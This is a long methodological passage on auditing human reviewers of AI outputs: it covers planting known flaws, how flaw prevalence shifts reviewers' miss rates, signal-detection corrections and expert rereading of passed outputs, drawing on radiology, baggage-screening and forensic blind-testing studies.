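An auditor who wants to measure ordinary performance should give reviewers no more feedback than they normally get. This usually means waiting until the audit is over, then showing them all their results at once. If the aim is to train reviewers or keep them alert, immediate feedback makes more sense, but the miss rate measured that way applies only while the feedback continues.

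Not telling reviewers about planted flaws is hard to defend when their jobs may depend on the results. The Houston laboratory told its examiners about blind testing before it began and explained its purpose, and it reports almost no resistance. The director also has a standing bet with analysts, who win a $10 gift card for correctly identifying a blind sample and owe him a dollar for mistaking a real case for one. He gave out roughly a dozen cards in about four years.

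The laboratory learned from the bet how analysts recognised its fakes. Toxicologists noticed that the handwriting on the forms was neater than a police officer's, so staff began filling in the fake forms with their other hand. A fingerprint specialist recognised one fake because nobody holds a crowbar the way the volunteer had held it. A planted flaw in an AI output can also be recognisable, for example if its sentence is shorter or plainer than those around it.

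Analysts recognised fewer than 5% of the 317 planted blood samples and four of the 141 planted fingerprint samples, too few to affect the results much. For example, if reviewers miss 97 of 323 planted flaws (30%) and recognise 16 others as planted, leaving out those 16 raises the miss rate only to about 32%. But rewarding reviewers for recognising flaws as planted could encourage them to look for signs of editing instead of mistakes, so a reward fits better in a pilot that tests the quality of the planted flaws than in the audit itself.

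The auditor should tell reviewers that some outputs will contain planted flaws without saying how many. Announcing a rate, such as 5%, would set reviewers' expectations more directly than seeing the flaws does. Even without a rate, the announcement may make reviewers more lenient about what they flag, as it seems to have done in Chen and Howe's experiments. If so, the auditor can't remove the effect, but she can keep comparisons between groups fair by giving them all the same announcement.

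### Comparing designs

The table compares four ways to arrange an audit.

| Design | What it can identify | What it can't identify | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low planting rate over a long period | The miss rate at that level of prevalence, and changes in it over time | What reviewers would miss without planting, and whether a change over time comes from the reviewers or the outputs | Permanent monitoring |
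| Two or more rates, assigned at random to reviewers or weeks | Whether misses depend on prevalence, and by how much | Whether the same pattern continues below the lowest rate | A one-off audit that has to describe ordinary work |
| Short, dense blocks | Whether reviewers can recognise the flaws when they expect them | The miss rate in ordinary work | Training, hiring, and comparing kinds of flaw |
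| A small arm without planted flaws, next to one with them | Whether planting changes how readily reviewers flag outputs | A precise miss rate, unless the arm is very large | An addition to any of the others |

**A single low rate** is the easiest to run, and an organisation that never stops planting doesn't need to correct the miss rate it measures. If the audit ends after six months, the auditor has measured the miss rate at only one flaw rate and can't tell how much it changes when flaws become rarer.

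Randomly assigning planting rates lets the auditor measure the miss rate at more than one prevalence. Suppose natural prevalence is 0.5% and the auditor plants flaws at 1% in some weeks and 10% in others, chosen at random. If the reviewer in the worked example responds like Fleck and Mitroff's observers, she will miss about 30% of planted flaws in the 1% weeks and 16% in the 10% weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the auditor needs about 130 planted flaws at each rate, which means 13,000 outputs at 1% and 1,300 at 10%. The auditor can then extrapolate from both results to estimate the miss rate at natural prevalence, provided she assumes a shape for the curve relating miss rate to prevalence.

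The auditor can assign the rates to reviewers instead of weeks. Epping and colleagues did this by randomly dividing the app's users into four groups, with 67 to 75 people taking part in each. Assigning rates this way keeps one rate from affecting behaviour under the next, but it needs many people. If reviewers' true miss rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, two groups of three reviewers will often differ by 8 points by chance. A team of six should therefore switch everybody between the rates in random order and discard the first outputs after each switch.

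Dense blocks need few outputs, since 323 planted flaws fit into 646 outputs if half are flawed. But on the same assumptions as before, the reviewer who misses 40% of flaws in ordinary work would miss only about 8% in such a block. The radiologists' laboratory session was a dense block, and they missed far fewer cancers there than in the clinic. A dense block still gives a useful lower limit on the miss rate in ordinary work. If reviewers miss half of the invented citations even when half the outputs are flawed, rarity isn't the main problem and they need better tools for checking sources.

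The unplanted arm contains no known flaws, so the auditor can't count misses there, but she can compare how many natural flaws reviewers catch in each arm. In the worked example, the reviewer caught 40 natural flaws in 10,000 outputs with planting and 30 in 10,000 without. If the auditor had divided the outputs between the arms at random, both would contain about the same number of natural flaws. The catch rate without planting would then be 30 ÷ 40 of the 80% measured with planting, or 60%, which gives the correct miss rate of 40%.

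With counts as small as 40 and 30, chance makes this estimate almost useless, because the miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 63%. Ten times as many outputs in each arm would narrow the range to roughly 30% to 48%.

False alarms are far more common than natural flaws, so a much smaller arm is enough to tell whether the reviewer's criterion has moved. In 1,000 outputs, she would wrongly flag about 50 with planting and 13 without, a gap too large to be chance. If the two arms have similar false alarm rates, planting probably hasn't made her more willing to flag, although she may still be reading more thoroughly.

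For most organisations with tens of thousands of outputs, the best choice is to plant flaws at two different rates, assigned to weeks at random, and to leave some weeks without planted flaws. No design lets an organisation with only a few thousand outputs estimate its ordinary miss rate precisely. It could plant 81 flaws at a 5% rate and report the result as the miss rate under audit conditions, with a warning that the ordinary rate may be much higher.

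If an AI reviewer handles each output in a separate session with its usual instructions, the auditor can plant a flaw in every second output and finish after 646 outputs.

### When the AI system improves

Natural flaws become rarer in AI outputs as companies replace their models with better ones. An auditor who keeps planting flaws at the same rate will then measure miss rates under conditions less and less like ordinary work.

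Suppose a new model lowers natural prevalence from 0.5% to 0.1% while the auditor continues to plant flaws at 5%. Experienced prevalence falls only from 5.5% to 5.1%, so the auditor still measures a miss rate of about 20%. If reviewers' criterion keeps rising as flaws become rarer in the way assumed above, their miss rate in ordinary work goes from 40% to about 56%. About six flaws then escape per 10,000 outputs, down from 20, but an auditor who relied on the 20% miss rate would expect only two of the ten natural flaws to escape.

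She could always plant flaws at, say, twice the natural rate. Reviewers would then meet flaws three times as often as in ordinary work, whatever the model. But the number of outputs required rises quickly as natural flaws become rarer. At a natural prevalence of 0.5%, she would need 32,300 outputs for a margin of ±5 points. At 0.1%, she would need 161,500, or 40,500 for a margin of ±10 points. As models improve, more auditors will have to plant well above the natural rate and estimate the ordinary miss rate by extrapolation.

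The auditor should measure natural prevalence again whenever the model changes, although this takes more work as flaws become rarer. Showing that prevalence is no higher than 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 outputs in a row without finding a flaw. She should also replace the planted flaws, since a new model may stop inventing citations and start making mistakes that nobody has planted.

### Removing planted flaws before anyone uses the outputs

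In the worked example, the reviewer passed 100 planted flaws, ten times the number of natural flaws that escaped. The planted flaws would also reach users if nobody stopped them. Even if the auditor recovers 90, the remaining 10 double the number of flawed outputs that reach users.

Houston takes care to keep its fake evidence out of real investigations. The local sheriff's office lets the laboratory add five invented people at a time to the regional fingerprint database, and removes them when the next five arrive. For tests that use the national ballistics database, the firearms manager uses guns with no history there, so that a test cartridge can't link somebody to a real crime.

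For AI outputs, the auditor should plant flaws only in copies. After the review, the system releases the original, whatever the reviewer decided about the copy. If the reviewer also fixed a natural flaw in the copy, somebody has to transfer that correction to the original. The auditor holds the batch until the list of withdrawn copies matches the list of planted flaws. With code, she should put the bug in a separate branch that nobody can merge into the product.

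When outputs can't be delayed, such as replies to customers in a live chat, the auditor can mix copies of old conversations into the reviewers' queue, as long as they look current. If the company trains its models on reviewed outputs, she also has to keep the planted copies out of the training data, because a flaw that the reviewer passed would be treated as an example of good work.

The auditor's records can also be wrong. A Houston analyst once reported both cocaine and methamphetamine in a blind sample meant to contain only cocaine. Further tests showed that the analyst was right and that the laboratory's quality staff had probably contaminated the sample while preparing it. When a reviewer flags something other than the planted flaw, the auditor should check whether it is a real mistake before counting it as a false alarm.

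## Correcting a measured miss rate to the natural flaw rate

An auditor who plants flaws at a high rate can measure the miss rate precisely, but her reviewers normally see fewer flaws. She can correct the miss rate in four ways, which differ in how much she has to assume.

Suppose an auditor plants 200 flaws in about 1,000 outputs, so that 20% of the outputs are flawed, counting natural flaws. The reviewers miss 30 of the planted flaws (15%) and wrongly flag 40 of roughly 800 sound outputs (5%). Their d′ is 1.04 + 1.64, or 2.68, and c is −½ (1.04 − 1.64), or 0.30. The auditor wants to know the miss rate in ordinary work, where only 0.5% of outputs are flawed.

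| Correction | What she needs besides the audit | Main assumption | Estimated miss rate at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a shift in criterion | Natural prevalence | She knows how far reviewers shift | 66% for the ideal shift, 27% for 30% of it |
| Use false alarms from unplanted work | Unplanted outputs, with every flag checked by hand | Reviewers search as well as they did in the audit | 26.5% |
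| Extrapolate from several planting rates | Planted flaws at two or more rates | The trend continues below the lowest rate | 28% |
| Report bounds | A thorough check of natural prevalence | The check finds every flaw | At most about 50% |

### Assuming how far the criterion moves

The simplest correction assumes that a lower flaw rate doesn't change d′ and only makes reviewers require more evidence before reporting a flaw. Under the formula for the ideal criterion, the criterion should shift by the change in log odds divided by d′. The formula also has a term for how much a miss matters, but it cancels out when the auditor compares two prevalences, provided that a miss matters as much to reviewers in the audit as in ordinary work.

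The log odds, L = ln[p/(1 − p)], are −1.39 at a prevalence of 20% and −5.29 at 0.5%. The difference is 3.91, and dividing it by 2.68 gives an ideal shift of 1.46. People usually make only part of the ideal shift, so the auditor multiplies it by a fraction f:

c in ordinary work = c in the audit + f × (L in the audit − L in ordinary work) ÷ d′

miss rate = 1 − Φ(d′/2 − c)

Φ (phi) reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion (NORM.S.DIST in Excel). With the full ideal shift, c rises from 0.30 to 1.76 and the reviewers miss 66% of flaws. With 30% of that shift, c rises to 0.74 and they miss 27%.

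The table shows how much the answer depends on f. The fractions 13%, 59% and 75% are the shares of the ideal shift that people made in three earlier studies.

| Fraction of the ideal shift | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Natural flaws that escape, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5.0% | 8 |
| 13% (radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study) | 20% | 3.3% | 10 |
| 30% | 27% | 1.9% | 14 |
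| 59% (Ishibashi and colleagues' novices) | 43% | 0.6% | 21 |
| 75% (Fleck and Mitroff's observers) | 52% | 0.3% | 26 |
| 100% | 66% | 0.1% | 33 |

Each increase of 0.1 in f, the fraction of the ideal shift that reviewers make, adds about five percentage points to the estimated miss rate. Nobody has measured f for people who review documents or AI outputs, so the auditor would have to choose a value, and her choice would determine the estimate. An audit with ten times as many planted flaws would not help, because the uncertainty is in f.

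The assumption of a fixed d′ can also fail. Evans and colleagues studied radiologists whose criterion was 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory. If their d′ had stayed at its laboratory value of 1.8, this shift would have raised their miss rate from 12% to 23%. Their miss rate in the clinic was 30%, and the rest of the increase came from a lower d′ there.

The correction is most useful for planning, because an auditor can use it to check whether prevalence could plausibly matter before she pays for more data. The false alarm rates in the table range from 5% to 0.1%, which suggests that a better approach is to observe the real rate.

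### Using false alarms from unplanted work

The auditor can't count misses in unplanted work, but she can count false alarms by checking every flagged output.

Suppose the reviewers read 10,000 outputs without planted flaws and flag 236. Checks show that 37 of the flagged outputs have natural flaws and 199 are sound. The false alarm rate is 199 divided by the number of sound outputs. The auditor doesn't know this number, but it is close to 9,950, and using 10,000 instead only lowers the rate from 2.00% to 1.99%.

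If d′ is the same in ordinary work as in the audit, the hit rate then follows from the definition of d′:

z(hit rate in ordinary work) = d′ + z(false alarm rate in ordinary work)

For a false alarm rate of 2%, z is −2.05, so z for the hit rate is 2.68 − 2.05, or 0.63, which gives a hit rate of 73.5% and a miss rate of 26.5%. The auditor doesn't have to guess how far the criterion moved, because she can calculate it from the false alarm rate. The method also works when the criterion shifts the other way. If the reviewers had become more lenient and wrongly flagged 8% of sound outputs, the same formula would give a miss rate of about 10%.

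Random sampling error in the three measured rates gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 36%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 200 planted flaws, and very little comes from the 10,000 unplanted outputs.

This is a derivation from signal detection theory. It relies on four assumptions:

- The two bell curves are equally wide.
- The reviewers read as thoroughly in ordinary work as in the audit.
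- Sound outputs are equally suspicious-looking in both.
- Planted flaws are as hard to spot as natural ones.

#### When the curves differ in width

If the curve for flawed outputs is wider, the slope s of the receiver operating characteristic curve in z-units is below 1, and the formula becomes

z(hit rate in ordinary work) = z(hit rate in the audit) + s × [z(false alarm rate in ordinary work) − z(false alarm rate in the audit)]

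A stricter cutoff loses fewer hits when the slope is lower. In the example, a slope of 0.6 gives a miss rate of 21.5% instead of 26.5%. It also lowers the predicted miss rate for the full ideal shift from 66% to 43%.

For baggage screening, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) made a strong case for a low slope in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. In one experiment, professional screeners judged 128 simulated bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. The researchers told the screeners to work as they would at a checkpoint for some blocks, and to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless for others.

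This resembles an audit that makes reviewers more suspicious, so it can test the formula. In the table, the suspicious blocks serve as the audit, and the miss rate in the normal blocks is predicted from the normal blocks' false alarm rate. Half of the prohibited items were familiar to the screeners from training, and the other half were new.

| | Familiar items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in suspicious blocks (25% false alarms) | 10% | 29% |
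| Predicted for normal blocks (9% false alarms), slope of 1 | 27% | 54% |
| Predicted for normal blocks, slope of 0.6 | 19% | 44% |
| Observed in normal blocks | 21% | 42% |

With a slope of 1, the formula overstates misses by 6 and 12 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, it is within two points both times. That slope came from earlier studies, so it was not fitted to these results. The calculation uses group averages and covers only the 21 of 31 screeners who changed their behaviour in response to the instruction. Eye-tracking showed that screeners looked at about the same share of the prohibited items under both instructions. The formula therefore worked under the conditions that suit it best, when screeners change their decisions but their search finds the same things.

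An auditor can estimate the slope for her own reviewers by asking them to rate their confidence in each verdict. In a second experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, 122 screeners answered "harmless" or "not harmless" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Together, the answers and ratings form a ten-point scale with nine possible cutoffs, each of which gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each screener. The average slope was 0.54 (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.60).

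The researchers recommend a slope of 0.5 for X-ray searches when no better information exists, but warn against applying it everywhere. They suggest the slope probably rises towards 1 when people are poor at the task. They also cite a study in which airport screeners had a lower d′ when targets were rare, which implies a slope above 1. At a slope of 1.3, the miss rate in the example would be 31%. No one has published a slope for reviewers of AI outputs, so an auditor who hasn't measured one should report the result for several slopes.

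#### When reviewers search less

When rarity makes reviewers stop searching sooner, as it did Wolfe and Van Wert's observers, the false alarm rate barely changes and the formula can fail to predict most of the rise in the miss rate. The reviewer in the earlier example checks reports of 20 claims. When flaws are common, she misses 19% of flawed reports and wrongly flags 5.5% of sound ones. The table gives three ways she might change when flaws become rare, with the miss rate the formula would predict from her new false alarm rate.

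| Change in the reviewer | New false alarm rate | Predicted miss rate | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter on each claim | 1.6% | 37% | 30% |
| Checks 15 claims instead of 19 | 4.4% | 22% | 36% |
| Both | 1.2% | 41% | 45% |

The formula overestimates the misses of a reviewer who has only become stricter and underestimates those of one who has only become less thorough. When a reviewer has become both, the errors partly cancel, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

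In Ishibashi and colleagues' baggage search, misses more than doubled at 6% prevalence while false alarms showed no reliable change, so an auditor who relied on false alarms would not have noticed the increase. False alarms also stayed the same across target rates in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*.

#### When sound outputs change or false alarms are rare

False alarms also depend on how suspicious the items without flaws look. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (Gallas, Chen and colleagues) reports five laboratory studies in which 20 radiologists read mammograms of women with dense breasts. In two of the studies, about 26% of the women had cancer, but the healthy cases differed. One study used mostly ordinary healthy cases, and the other used healthy cases that had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to ask for more tests.

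The false alarm rate for film mammograms was 43% with the ordinary cases and 59% with the suspicious ones. If this rise is treated as a more lenient criterion, the formula (with a slope of 1) predicts that misses fell from 27% to 15%, but they fell only to 25%. For digital mammograms the formula also predicts 15%, but radiologists missed 29%, about the same as with the ordinary cases. An auditor should therefore compare false alarms on outputs of the same kind, from the same AI model, and preferably choose at random which outputs go into the audit.

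The method also becomes unreliable when reviewers rarely raise false alarms, which is likely when they check facts against a source. Suppose they wrongly flag 0.2% of sound outputs in the audit and one in 2,000 in ordinary work. The formula then gives a miss rate of 27%. But a single false alarm in 2,000 outputs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.28%, so the predicted miss rate could be anywhere from 13% to 62%. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, the method shows only that their criterion is high.

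### Extrapolating from several planting rates

An auditor who measures the miss rate at two or more planting rates can see how it changes with prevalence and extend the trend down to the natural rate. She doesn't need to know whether reviewers became stricter or read less, because the trend includes both. The extrapolation requires a scale on which the trend is roughly a straight line.

The formula for the criterion shift suggests log odds. If reviewers always make the same fraction of the ideal shift and d′ stays fixed, then z for the hit rate changes in a straight line with the log odds of a flaw:

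z(hit rate) = a + b × ln[p/(1 − p)]

Here p is experienced prevalence, and the slope b equals f ÷ d′. If b is positive, the miss rate rises as flaws become rarer. If b is negative, the miss rate falls, and if b = 0, prevalence doesn't affect it. The auditor can estimate a and b from her data without knowing f or d′ separately.

Suppose she adds two sparser rounds to the original audit and plants 200 flaws in each. She assigns the rates to weeks at random and excludes each reviewer's first outputs after a change. These are invented figures:

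| Experienced prevalence | Log odds | Planted flaws | Missed | z(hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 1.04 |
| 5% | −2.94 | 200 | 38 (19%) | 0.88 |
| 2% | −3.89 | 200 | 46 (23%) | 0.74 |

The three rounds take about 19,000 outputs, of which the sparsest accounts for more than 13,000.

The auditor fits the line with a probit regression, which most statistics packages include. Each planted flaw is one row of data, with "caught" or "missed" as the outcome and the log odds of the prevalence as the predictor. Here the fit gives roughly a = 1.21 and b = 0.12. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the log odds are −5.29, so z for the hit rate is 1.21 − 0.12 × 5.29, or about 0.58, and the estimated miss rate is 28%.

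#### An honest interval

The standard error of b is 0.058, so its 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to 0.23. The interval for the miss rate at a flaw rate of 0.5% is 19% to 39%, which is wider than the interval for any of the three measured rates because the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance from the data.

The auditor should widen the interval further, partly because flaws are clustered by reviewer. With a design effect of 2, it becomes 16% to 44%. She can estimate the effect of this clustering by adding a random effect for each reviewer to the regression.

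The other reason is that she chose the scale. If she fits a straight line against prevalence itself instead of its log odds, the line passes well within the margin of error of all three measurements, but it predicts a miss rate of 22% instead of 28%. Three rates and 600 flaws are too little data to tell the two lines apart. A fair summary would be that the miss rate is between 15% and 45%, most likely a little under 30%.

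Planting all 600 flaws at the two extreme rates, with 300 at each, would narrow the simple interval slightly, to between 20% and 37%. But the auditor could not then detect a bend in the trend, and a bend would matter more than the three or four points of precision gained.

### How the corrections perform on published data

Researchers in radiology and baggage screening have tended to avoid this problem instead of correcting for it. Gallas and colleagues, for example, compared film and digital mammography mainly by AUC, which hardly changed with prevalence. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, half of the 258 cases were malignant, and the researchers told readers this so that an undisclosed mix wouldn't distort their thresholds. But the readers still judged each case knowing that it was as likely to be malignant as not. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a, a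 version of d′ for curves of unequal width. These approaches help to compare machines or people, but they don't give the miss rate in ordinary work.

Several studies report misses at three or more prevalences, so the extrapolation can be tested against their results. For each study below, the predicted miss rate at the lowest prevalence comes from a line through the results at the two higher ones. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the missing middle figure for the 2005 baggage search, a 16% miss rate at 10% prevalence.

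| Study | Prevalences used | Prevalence predicted | Predicted from log odds | Predicted from prevalence itself | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, baggage search | 50%, 10% | 1% | 32% | 19% | 30% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, mixed targets | 44%, 10% | 1% | 50% | 30% | 52% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | 50%, 10% | 2% | 29% | 21% | 31% |
| Ishibashi and colleagues, baggage search | 94%, 50% | 6% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
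| Gallas and colleagues, film | 46%, 27% | 11% | 33% | 31% | 31% |
| Gallas and colleagues, digital | 46%, 27% | 11% | 32% | 31% | 32% |

The log-odds line is within about two percentage points of the observed rate in every row. The straight line in prevalence does equally well in the last three rows but badly understates misses when the predicted prevalence is 1% or 2%, the range an auditor cares about. This difference is the best available reason to extrapolate on the log-odds scale. It agrees with the logarithmic trend in the airport game and counts against using the straight line that Caruso and colleagues fitted.

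These tests are easier than the problem an auditor faces. All of them use images, and most use laboratory observers who did the same task throughout. None includes a prevalence below 1%. The airport game does, and its players' detection rate probably fell more steeply than any line in the table predicts.

The slopes in these studies also vary widely. In the four rows of baggage and tool searches, b is roughly 0.2 to 0.3. It is about 0.12 for Gallas and colleagues' radiologists, and 0.03 for drivers in the road-hazard experiment who got no feedback on individual answers. An auditor who has measured only one planting rate could borrow a slope from one of these studies, but in the worked example the miss rate at 0.5% would be 18% with a slope of 0.03, 27% with 0.11 and 55% with 0.30. Caruso and colleagues found no sign across studies that feedback changes how steeply the criterion varies with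 prevalence, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

#### From the laboratory to the clinic

Gallas and colleagues took their mammograms from a clinical trial that had enrolled nearly 50,000 women. Among the trial's women with dense breasts, 0.8% had cancer. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory results with the trial's, and the same figures can be used to test the corrections. The predictions in the next table start from the laboratory study with the lowest prevalence, 10.6%, except for the extrapolation, which uses all three laboratory rates. The last column uses Evans and colleagues' results, where prevalence fell from 50% in the laboratory to about 1% in the clinic.

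| | Film, Gallas and colleagues | Digital, Gallas and colleagues | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in the laboratory | 31% | 32% | 12% |
| Predicted from the ideal criterion shift | Over 99% | Over 99% | 92% |
| Predicted from 30% of that shift | 73% | 73% | 34% |
| Predicted from false alarms, slope of 1 | 71% | 72% | 17% |
| Predicted from false alarms, slope of 0.6 | 55% | 57% | 15% |
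| Extrapolated on log odds | 44% | 43% | Not possible from one rate |
| Missed in the clinic | 56% | 43% | 30% |

No correction is right in all three columns. The ideal shift fails completely because it becomes enormous when d′ is low. The correction based on false alarms with a slope of 0.6 is almost right for film, overshoots for digital mammograms and predicts only half of the misses in the Evans study. That study had only 50 healthy cases in the clinic, so although it measured a false alarm rate of 20%, the true rate could have been from about 11% to 33%. With a false alarm rate of 11% and a slope of 1, the predicted miss rate would have been 28%, close to the 30% that radiologists missed.

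Extrapolation appears to work for digital mammograms, but this is probably luck. Extending the laboratory false alarm rates in the same way gives 28% for digital and 36% for film, but the trial's radiologists had rates of 9% and 10%. Something other than prevalence must have changed between the laboratory and the clinic.

The laboratory differed from the trial in many such ways. The trial's radiologists could compare each image with the woman's earlier mammograms, and their decisions affected real patients. The laboratory lacked the original software for processing the digital images and used uncalibrated monitors, so the film comparison is less confounded. Extrapolation understated the miss rate on film by 12 percentage points, more than chance would readily explain given the trial's 165 cancers. An auditor would do better to vary the planting rate within ordinary work, as in the three rounds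 above, than to extrapolate from a special session.

### Reporting bounds

An auditor who trusts none of these models can still limit the range of possible miss rates. The natural flaws that reviewers caught in unplanted work are the most useful evidence, because they don't depend on planted flaws.

In the example, reviewers caught 37 natural flaws in 10,000 unplanted outputs. The auditor has also taken a random sample of 5,000 outputs of the same kind, checked every figure and citation against its source, and found 25 flawed outputs. Natural prevalence is then 0.5%, with a confidence interval from 0.32% to 0.74%, so the 10,000 outputs probably held between 32 and 74 flaws. They can't have held fewer than 37, since the reviewers caught that many. The upper limit on the miss rate is

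1 − (natural flaws caught) ÷ (outputs × highest plausible prevalence)

which is 1 − 37 ÷ 74, or 50%. The lower limit is 0, because the batch may have held only the 37 flaws that the reviewers found. Chance in the count of 37 makes the true limits a little wider.

The upper limit depends on how well the auditor measures natural prevalence. If she had checked 1,000 outputs and found five flaws, the highest plausible prevalence would be 1.2% and the upper limit would rise to about 70%. If her check overlooks flaws, she will underestimate prevalence and the limit will be too low.

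She can raise the lower limit to 15%, the miss rate in the audit, if she assumes that reviewers don't catch a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. That assumption is reasonable for factual errors but risky for matters of degree such as tone, because reviewers may start counting milder cases as flaws when flaws are rare.

The 66% miss rate from the ideal shift in criterion isn't a safe upper limit, even though people in experiments have shifted less than the ideal. It accounts only for changes in the criterion. A reviewer who decides that flaws are too rare to be worth checking for will miss nearly all of them, as the model of checking effort predicts.

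A range of 15% to 50% for the miss rate may be precise enough for a decision. In the batch of 10,000, between about seven and 37 flawed outputs would have escaped. A company that can accept 40 doesn't need a better estimate, and neither does one that can accept only five, because its reviewers miss too many flaws even at the low end of the range. Measuring at several planting rates is worth paying for only if the company's limit falls between seven and 37.

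The lower limit also assumes that natural flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones, and this may become less true as flaws become rarer. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a population in which a disease becomes rarer because everyone shifts towards health. A test with a fixed threshold then catches a smaller share of the remaining cases, and its sensitivity and specificity vary by 30% over the range the paper considers. As an AI system improves, its most obvious mistakes may likewise disappear first. Reviewers would then miss a larger share of the remaining flaws, even if their criterion and effort stayed the same.

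Correcting for prevalence also doesn't help if planted flaws look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some projected threats at airports look artificial because of visual artefacts. Artificial-looking planted flaws don't affect the upper limit from natural catches, because it depends only on flaws the AI system made itself.

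## Checking whether a corrected miss rate can be trusted

Every correction for prevalence depends on assumptions about reviewers that may be wrong. The auditor can test the corrected miss rate by asking independent experts to check a random sample of the outputs without planted flaws that reviewers passed. She then compares the number of flaws they find with the number the corrected rate predicts.

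### How many outputs to reread

Reviewers pass nearly everything, so the share of passed outputs that contain a flaw is roughly the natural prevalence multiplied by the miss rate. If natural prevalence is 0.5% and reviewers miss a quarter of flaws, about 0.125% of passed outputs, or one in 800, contain a flaw.

Experts who reread 800 outputs should therefore find about one flaw, but 37% of the time they will find none. In 8,000 outputs, they should find about ten flaws if the corrected rate is accurate, or about 20 if reviewers miss half. A reasonable rule is to reject the corrected rate if they find 16 or more. The auditor would then reject an accurate rate about 5% of the time and detect the doubled miss rate about 84% of the time. If the experts find four or fewer flaws, the corrected rate is probably too high.

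If each check takes half an hour, 8,000 checks take 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one expert's time. An organisation could spread the work over a year by rereading about 150 passed outputs a week, as long as it doesn't replace the AI system in the meantime.

If the experts find 20 flaws instead of 10, reviewers may be missing more than the auditor thought, or the outputs may contain more flaws. She can tell which by counting the natural flaws that reviewers caught. Suppose reviewers passed 80,000 outputs and caught 300 natural flaws in the same period. If the experts find 10 flaws in a sample of 8,000 passed outputs, there are probably about 100 among all 80,000, so reviewers missed 100 of 400, or 25%. If the experts find 20 and reviewers caught only 200, the miss rate is 50%. If the experts find 20 and reviewers caught 600, the miss rate is still 25%, but natural prevalence is about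 1% instead of 0.5%.

This estimate doesn't use the planted flaws, so it can reveal that they were too easy. But it isn't precise. After finding ten flaws, the auditor can only say that the miss rate is probably between 14% and 38%.

### When the experts make mistakes

The experts will miss flaws too. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in medical notes written by three commercial AI products, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians and the vendor's automated reviewer checked the same AI-written notes. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and the automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians overlooked about three quarters of the flawed notes. But some of its extra findings may be false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in the comparison.

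The auditor can measure the experts' miss rate by planting flaws in their sample. She can plant them at a high rate, because she wants the experts to be as alert as possible and doesn't need their ordinary miss rate. Flaws that reviewers missed in the original audit are good ones to reuse, since the natural flaws left in passed outputs are probably subtle too. If the experts catch 80% of the planted flaws, the auditor should expect them to find eight natural flaws instead of ten.

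Experts can also call a sound output flawed, and this matters more when flaws are rare. If they do this for only 0.5% of a sample of 8,000 outputs, they will report about 40 false flaws, four times the number of real ones, so someone else must confirm each finding. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), AI models proposed the possible errors for the census, and a panel of models accepted only about one in ten.

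Experts should check outputs against their sources, such as the accounts behind a financial report, rather than against a model answer. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one difference that mattered, and the average was seven to 11 per note.

The auditor should also mix in some outputs that reviewers flagged, so the experts can't assume that reviewers passed everything they see. Fox and colleagues separate the verdicts their physician gave without seeing the machine's answer from those given with the answer in view. They call the second kind "endorsements", because the physician had merely not objected.

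Finally, the experts need to see the whole output. In one of Fox and colleagues' tests, the physician was asked to judge ten alleged omissions but usually saw only part of the note. The physician declined to judge two because the missing fact might have been elsewhere in the note.

### Sampling risky outputs more heavily

The auditor can reread fewer outputs if she can guess where the missed flaws are. She might expect more of them in outputs that have many figures or that reviewers passed unusually quickly. She then samples the riskier group more heavily and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

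Suppose the riskiest tenth of the 80,000 passed outputs holds 80% of the 100 missed flaws. The auditor samples 1,600 of these 8,000 outputs and 2,400 of the other 72,000, so each sampled output represents five outputs in the risky group and 30 in the rest. She should expect to find 16 flaws in the risky group and none or one in the rest (0.67 on average). The weighted total is 16 × 5 + 0.67 × 30, or about 100. This estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of 8,000 outputs, but she checks only half as many.

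If the risky group contains a share a of the outputs and a share w of the missed flaws, the best split reduces the number of outputs to reread to this fraction of a simple random sample:

(√(aw) + √((1 − a)(1 − w)))²

The table applies this to a risky group that contains a tenth of the outputs.

| Share of missed flaws in the riskiest tenth | Outputs to reread |
|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 8,000 |
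| 50% | 6,400 |
| 80% | 4,000 |
| 90% | 2,900 |

The saving is small unless the auditor can predict risk well. She also can't skip the low-risk group, because even if the experts find nothing in its 2,400 sampled outputs, the remaining outputs could contain as many as 90 flaws.

An AI checker could help with the sorting. The one in *To Err Is Human* found 60% of the errors that researchers had inserted into papers. If a checker flagged only 1% of the passed outputs and that 1% contained 60% of the missed flaws, the auditor would again need to reread only half as many outputs.

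AI checkers often miss omissions, which could bias the choice of risky outputs. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%. Outputs with omissions would therefore mostly end up in the low-risk group, which is sampled least.

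### Enriched case sets in medicine

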